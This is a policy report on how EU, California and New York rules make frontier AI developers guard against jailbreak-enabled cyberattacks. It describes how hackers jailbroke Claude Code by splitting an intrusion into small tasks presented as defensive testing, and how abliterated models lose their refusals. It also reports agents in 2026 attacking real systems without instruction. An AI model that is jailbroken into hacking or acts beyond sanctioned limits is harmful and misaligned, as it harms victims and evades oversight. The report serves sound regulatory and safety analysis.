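# Regulating AI developers to prevent jailbreak-enabled cyberattacks

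## Jailbreaks, cyber capability and the kinds of rule proposed

The most capable general-purpose AI models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Lawmakers usually call these frontier models and often define them by the computing power used to train them. Developers add protections to stop customers from using this ability against other people's systems, but some customers get past the protections with specially worded prompts, called jailbreaks. In 2025, hackers working for a state did so in an espionage campaign. Legislators and officials in the United States, the European Union and Britain have written or proposed rules to make such attacks harder, mostly by placing duties on developers. Whether those duties can work depends a good deal on how the protections fail.

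### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a model. Developers use several at once because each misses some misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" in its description of Claude Fable 5, a model that a US export control order took offline for a time in 2026. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge harmful. Monitoring means searching records of past use for patterns of abuse and closing accounts. A developer can also limit access to chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept off the commercial market and supplied to a project for defending critical software, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*,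 a briefing from a British research institute.

Classifiers are the layer with the clearest published numbers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may do. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. In the company's tests, the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The developer must also decide how strict to make a classifier. Anthropic sets Fable 5's biology classifiers to block some requests that are very likely harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and sends all blocked requests to a less capable model. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also turns away more honest users.

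*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as a practice in which "users circumvent safety controls with adversarial prompts". A narrow jailbreak unlocks one blocked behaviour, such as writing an exploit for one type of flaw, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them, so whoever finds one can reuse it for other tasks or pass it on. Anthropic built its classifiers particularly to guard against universal jailbreaks, and testers have begun to measure what it takes to find one.

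A rule that treated every jailbreak as a violation would probably put every developer in breach. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that attackers will still be able to exploit the line between harmful and harmless requests, because classifiers only approximate it and no model generalises perfectly from its training data. It also thinks developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. On that view, a regulator can reasonably require developers to make jailbreaks difficult, but not to prevent them all.

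### Dual use

Cyber misuse is harder to block than most other kinds because so much of the work is dual use, or useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, the people who maintain a web server might give a model its source code and ask for a list of security flaws to fix. Since much server software is public, an intruder planning to break into machines that run the server could make the same request in the same words. The prompt rarely reveals the intent, and a classifier has little other information to use.

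Anthropic uses much the same example to explain why it does not block all security work on Fable 5. It wants defenders to scan their own code, though the same ability "could, in the wrong hands, be the precursor to a cyberattack". Its classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. The low-risk dual-use category overlaps considerably with the safety margin, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some ordinary security work.

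Safeguards that block too much can do serious harm. The journalist Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand in a single month. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in September, summarises an argument by Horne's colleague Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, overly strict safeguards further slow defenders, who are already slower than attackers.

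### The 2025 Claude campaign

The best-documented jailbreak in a real attack is one Anthropic discovered on its own service in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a hacking group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

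The hackers built a framework around Claude that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of the model. They disguised the work as defensive testing for a security firm, and each job looked legitimate by itself. In this way they got Claude to map networks, find and test flaws, write exploit code, collect passwords, use them to reach further machines, and sort the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Claude also kept written records of the whole operation, and there is some evidence that the hackers then handed their access to other teams.

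Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence that the company sets out, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and exploiting it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the extraction of a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. People chose the targets. They also decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take, which came to perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At its peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published a figure of thousands per second, and corrected it the next day.)

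Anthropic estimated these figures from the tempo and volume of requests, and they measure shares of the work done, not of the skill involved. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Refusal training did not stop the campaign at the start. Anthropic eventually detected it because of the sustained activity, and over the following ten days closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. The public learned of the case on 13 November, about two months after the discovery, because the company chose to publish it.

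Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security programs that anyone can download, so Claude added mostly labour and speed. The NCSC sees a similar pattern in more recent attacks. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test for uplift that measured only knowledge an attacker could not get elsewhere would miss nearly all of these gains.

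### What models can do now

AI cyber capability has advanced a long way since that campaign. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by a wide margin. The institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier ones it had no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.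 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result indicates what a complete jailbreak might unlock, not what an ordinary customer gets. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two further limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

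### The House demonstration and open-weight models

Members of the US House of Representatives saw unprotected models on 22 April 2026, in a closed-door session with researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security and hosted by the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Members typed in prompts themselves (Battafarano, *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*). *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), a reprinted Politico article, describes NCITE research in which users asked two models for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

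The session was mostly about terrorism, so it is weak evidence about hacking. It is also weak evidence about jailbreaks in the usual sense, because NCITE's unprotected models were "abliterated", meaning someone had deactivated their internal refusal mechanism. That requires access to the model's parameters but no clever prompting. The Politico article also calls the Claude campaign the first "fully automated cyberattack", but in Anthropic's account, people approved each escalation.

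Anyone can make this kind of alteration to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run and change. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. AI Security Institute researchers found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, would be available by about the middle of 2027. The NCSC already cites cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models as reasons attacks have become less expensive.

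### Agents that act on their own

In all these cases a person wanted the harm. A different problem appeared in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) attacked real systems without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute had such an incident in July while testing several models on a security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Martin noted that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic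 means such as reusing exposed passwords.

A developer can respond to a person using a jailbreak by refusing the request, blocking the output or closing the account. These measures do little about an agent whose instructions were innocent, so the developer has to seal off the test environment and monitor what the agent does. Many bills cover both problems with the same clauses, though often only one of them prompted the bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, appeared days after OpenAI's disclosure. A power to shut down dangerous models would also apply to a model that criminals had jailbroken.

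### Five kinds of duty

Developers already do voluntarily some of what regulators want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework for frontier models in 2025, and that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. A legal rule can impose five kinds of duty, alone or in combination.

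- A duty to test makes the developer find out what a model can do, usually before release. It can cover the model's raw capability, which is what Zero Energy measured, or the strength of the safeguards, which testers judge by red-teaming, that is, by attacking the system as an adversary would. A law that names only one of these leaves the other unknown. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.
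- A duty to block requires safeguards against particular uses. For cyber offence this is the hardest duty to draft, because somebody has to decide which dual-use requests fall on the wrong side of the line and how much effort a jailbreak must take before the safeguard counts as adequate.
- A duty to report obliges the developer to tell the authorities about attacks, about newly found jailbreaks, or about both. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign as a whole because the requests ran through its own service, and each victim could see only its own part. CNAS wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and rate their severity. It also proposes monthly meetings between developers, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.
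- A duty to submit to outside checks opens the model, or the developer's records, to a government tester or an independent auditor. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with the safeguards off, which takes the developer's cooperation. A legal duty would mean that the developer could no longer decline.
- A duty to withdraw a model on order lets the government have it taken out of service. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it deems too dangerous, and would make the companies build the technical means to comply. Such an order can work on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It cannot reach the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

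## The EU AI Act and its code of practice on cyber offence

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act puts all five kinds of duty on the developers of the most capable models. Article 55, the central provision on these developers, is short and mentions neither jailbreaks nor attacks carried out with a model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out the details. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

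### Whom the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Article 55 covers only "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which match or exceed the most advanced models in capability and could therefore do harm on a large scale. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on these questions are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the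 Commission bases its enforcement on them.

When the Act passed, its training-compute threshold covered a handful of models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worried that it would soon cover far too many. In a statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they said they had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold or adding other criteria, including capability. For cyber offence, a capability test would make more sense, since training compute is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack.

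Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Article 55, the code and its signatories

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives developers, which the Act calls providers, four duties. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also keep the models and their hardware adequately secure, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can strip out its safeguards. The code's minimum security standard includes protection against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget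 of up to €1 million.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed and are implementing the code.

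Signing the code has a fairly modest legal effect. A signatory may use the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

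Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity with the Act for harmonised standards, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code also brings it. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had breached the Act, even if the signatory had followed every measure in the code.

### What providers must test

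Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The code defines it as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do. Its examples are automated discovery of flaws, exploit writing, operational use and the scaling of attacks. Including scaling is important because it covers the kind of help that Claude gave in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" leave room for argument about whether the definition covers a model that helps many ordinary criminals exploit old weaknesses, which is closer to what Britain's NCSC has been seeing.

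Evaluations must measure the model's full capabilities. Testers should use the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate, and must match the prompting skill and tools of the relevant attackers. They also need enough computing power for long runs. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Testers must also reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test. The British institute's Zero Energy exercise is roughly the kind of test the code describes.

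Providers must test the safeguards separately, "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". They must consider how far people have already got around the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken in future. They then report the results to the AI Office, comparing the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the fully unlocked model. This comparison lets a regulator see how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards working.

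### What providers must block

Signatories to the code commit to safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code again gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. They can choose among measures such as filtering the training data, monitoring requests and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The code does not list forbidden requests.

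A successful jailbreak does not by itself put a signatory in breach. The code does not specify how often attacks may succeed or how much effort they must require. Safeguards are sufficient if they reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the provider proposes the criteria for what is acceptable. This seems sensible because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but it gives officials little basis for judging a disputed safeguard.

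The code also leaves each company to decide which dual-use requests to refuse. It encourages precise methods that preserve a model's beneficial uses, and the robustness it requires depends on how the provider releases the model. A provider that serves a few vetted customers can reasonably do less than one that sells to everyone, while an open-weight developer must account for users who retrain the model.

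### What providers must report

The deadline for a first report runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
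| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The first report need not include this analysis, so the AI Office might learn about an attack within days but about the jailbreak behind it only months later.

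The five-day rule would probably apply to a case like the 2025 campaign, and the AI Office would hear of it much sooner than the public did. But the code does not require anyone to publish the report.

The code sets no fixed deadline for reporting jailbreaks that nobody has yet used in an attack. If discovering one seriously undermines the provider's case that the risk is acceptable, the provider must update its report on the model, but only within "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office might therefore not hear of a universal jailbreak until weeks after a researcher finds it. CNAS's proposal to collect jailbreak reports centrally addresses this gap, though for the United States.

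### Who checks

Before release, both the provider's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The code allows two exceptions to the outside evaluation. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. A new frontier model will rarely qualify on cyber offence, because its benchmark scores can be no more than trivially higher than the earlier model's. The second is for a provider that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The provider must then treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty.

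After release, the provider must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules usefully protect people who look for jailbreaks. The provider still chooses the evaluators, but it must publish its selection criteria for those who work after release.

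The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may appoint independent experts to do the work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for access to the source code, the parameters and the servers that host the model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office does not depend on the developer's cooperation, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

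### What the sanctions are

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a company breaches the Act intentionally or negligently, supplies misleading or incomplete information, or refuses access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

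A fine comes late if attackers are already using a model. The Commission can act sooner by requesting that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in June 2026, did not change these powers. It postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 92 or Article 101, and enforcement began on the planned date.

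### From a worrying test result to release

Suppose a signatory finds during training that its new model can break into a well-defended simulated company network. The signatory would then have to take these steps.

1. The company notifies the Commission that it is developing a model in the systemic-risk class, if it has not already done so. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, it must approve a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers and the safeguards each tier calls for. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of approval.
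2. It writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. In one, a criminal group might jailbreak the model and use it against hospitals.
3. Its own staff and outside evaluators test the model's hacking ability without safeguards, and then test whether the safeguards withstand attack.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds an allowance for error, and compares the result with its tiers. (The code calls this allowance a "safety margin", a different thing from the band of harmless requests that a classifier blocks.)
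5. If the risk is too high, the company holds back or restricts the release and strengthens the safeguards. It might add classifiers or admit only vetted customers. It then repeats the whole assessment, as often as necessary.
6. Once it judges the risk acceptable, it writes a report that gives its reasons, the conditions under which they would cease to hold, the test results and any outside evaluations. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office must have the report by the time of release, although a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.
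7. The company releases the model and monitors its use. It updates the report at least every six months if the model is still among its most capable, with a few exceptions.

No official has to approve the release. The company decides in step 5 by its own criteria, and the AI Office can challenge the decision afterwards.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The code does not specify how much hacking ability is too much, so a company that wants to release a model can set its own limit. The tiers must be measurable, based on capability and justified in writing, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions about release while both following the code, and competition gives each a reason to be lenient.

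Gardhouse and colleagues argue that so much discretion could dilute the constraints on AI agents. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises, makes a similar complaint. Its signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. (The two criticisms are not fully independent. The Future Society, a think tank behind the letter, employs two of the three authors of *Regulating AI Agents* as senior associates.)

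In its defence, the Commission is not bound by the risk tiers a company sets. The law requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a company that set a tier far too high would probably breach that duty. The AI Office can ask for the company's reasoning, run its own tests and request further safeguards. It can also compare companies' frameworks, which should make an unusually lax one easy to spot.

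Time and staff are bigger problems. The AI Office receives the full test results only around the day of release, so it will usually be examining a model that customers already have. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Models also improve so quickly that a company could replace a model before a slow investigation of it ends. The Commission's powers are probably better at deterring false or empty reports than at correcting a tier that is somewhat too generous.

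### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has begun cautiously. It says it prefers technical dialogues with providers and will use its formal powers only where these are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the approach before August "very cooperative". The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

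The best-known cases so far concern agents that attacked outside organisations on their own. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks. Uuk, citing press reports, writes that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are still requests for information, and the open letter urged the Commission to follow them up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

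Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, thinks the Office should be more active. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports his complaint that the EU learned of the OpenAI models' intrusion at Hugging Face from a company blog post. If he is right, either the reporting duty failed in its first prominent case or OpenAI did not think the duty applied. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, when the company disclosed the intrusion.

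### Misuse of agents, and models that escape from tests

Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act deals with the malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. This is largely because most of the Act's substantive duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the use its provider intends. No legitimate company intends its programming agent to break into computer networks, so the agent can easily fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus has also postponed those rules. The Act addresses this misuse indirectly, through the duties on the provider of the underlying model.

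This indirect route has some advantages. One safeguard in the model can protect every agent that other companies build on it, and the hackers of 2025, who built their own framework around Claude, were unlikely to follow rules for system builders. But a model provider cannot foresee every combination of tools and instructions the model will be used with. The code partly addresses this by requiring providers to test the model with the tools they expect users to have.

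Euronews reports doubt about whether the Act covers agents that escape from a developer's own tests. The doubt may come from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. The answer could depend on whether the escaped model was already on the market. Jailbreaks by ordinary customers do not raise this difficulty, because the models they can reach are already on the market.

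## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the dispute over preemption

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's legislators had earlier tried to enact a stricter law.

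### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, defences against theft of the model, and the means to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

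Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. This would have covered a hacker who jailbroke a model to get help. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A serious universal jailbreak might therefore have been reportable before anyone used it in an attack.

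Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold, so the threshold was probably not his main objection.

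After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency and incident reporting. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill that followed, SB 53, the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still report incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model.

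Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased parameters from theft. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not prescribe any particular test or require anyone to try to jailbreak the model.

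SB 53 doesn't say what a developer must block or how strong its safeguards should be. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate, but it sets the standard itself. Suppose one developer promises to withstand weeks of expert red-teaming before each release, and another promises only to train its model to refuse obvious requests for malware. Both comply if they keep their promises, but the first is much more likely to break the law because its promise is harder to keep. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code does at least require safeguards to be robust under attack.

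The law covers cyberattacks even more narrowly. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model itself carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to several serious crimes, such as theft and extortion.

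A person who jailbreaks a model and directs it against a target is supervising it. In the 2025 Claude campaign, people chose the targets and approved each escalation, so the campaign would probably have fallen outside the definition even if it had done a billion dollars of damage. California's Attorney General could argue that a human who reviews hours of machine work in a few minutes provides no "meaningful" oversight, and that argument will get stronger as models need less help. But although the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its findings as a malicious use that could pose catastrophic risks, the definition it adopted leaves out most such hacking so far.

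The reporting duty depends on the same definition. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four things count as incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- death or injury that results from theft of, or tampering with, the model's parameters;
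- death or injury that results from loss of control of the model;
- deception by the model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially raises catastrophic risk.

The list does not include newly discovered jailbreaks or ordinary data thefts carried out with them. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would probably not qualify either, unless OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI's monitoring.

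No official approves a release, and the law does not require an audit. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Officials therefore depend heavily on insiders to learn whether a company follows its framework. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

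The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The publicity would probably hurt the largest developers more than that penalty. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

### The RAISE Act as amended

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

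The amendments to the RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's. The original bill used computing power and training cost to determine which models it covered, while the final one uses California's test of who is covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's law therefore has the same gap for hacking directed by a person.

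The differences are mostly in reporting and supervision.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

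New York's new office is probably the most important of these. It can write further rules, and it is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers. An active office might use its rules to require much more detail about how developers test their safeguards, although setting a minimum strength for those safeguards might go beyond what the law allows. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

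### Enforcement in 2026 and suits under older laws

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but the public can see little of how its reporting duty is working in practice because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027, in anonymised and aggregated form.

The best-known accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI treated the programming model as a high cyber risk, but said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 gives the state no standard for judging whether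 the model was adequately protected against misuse.

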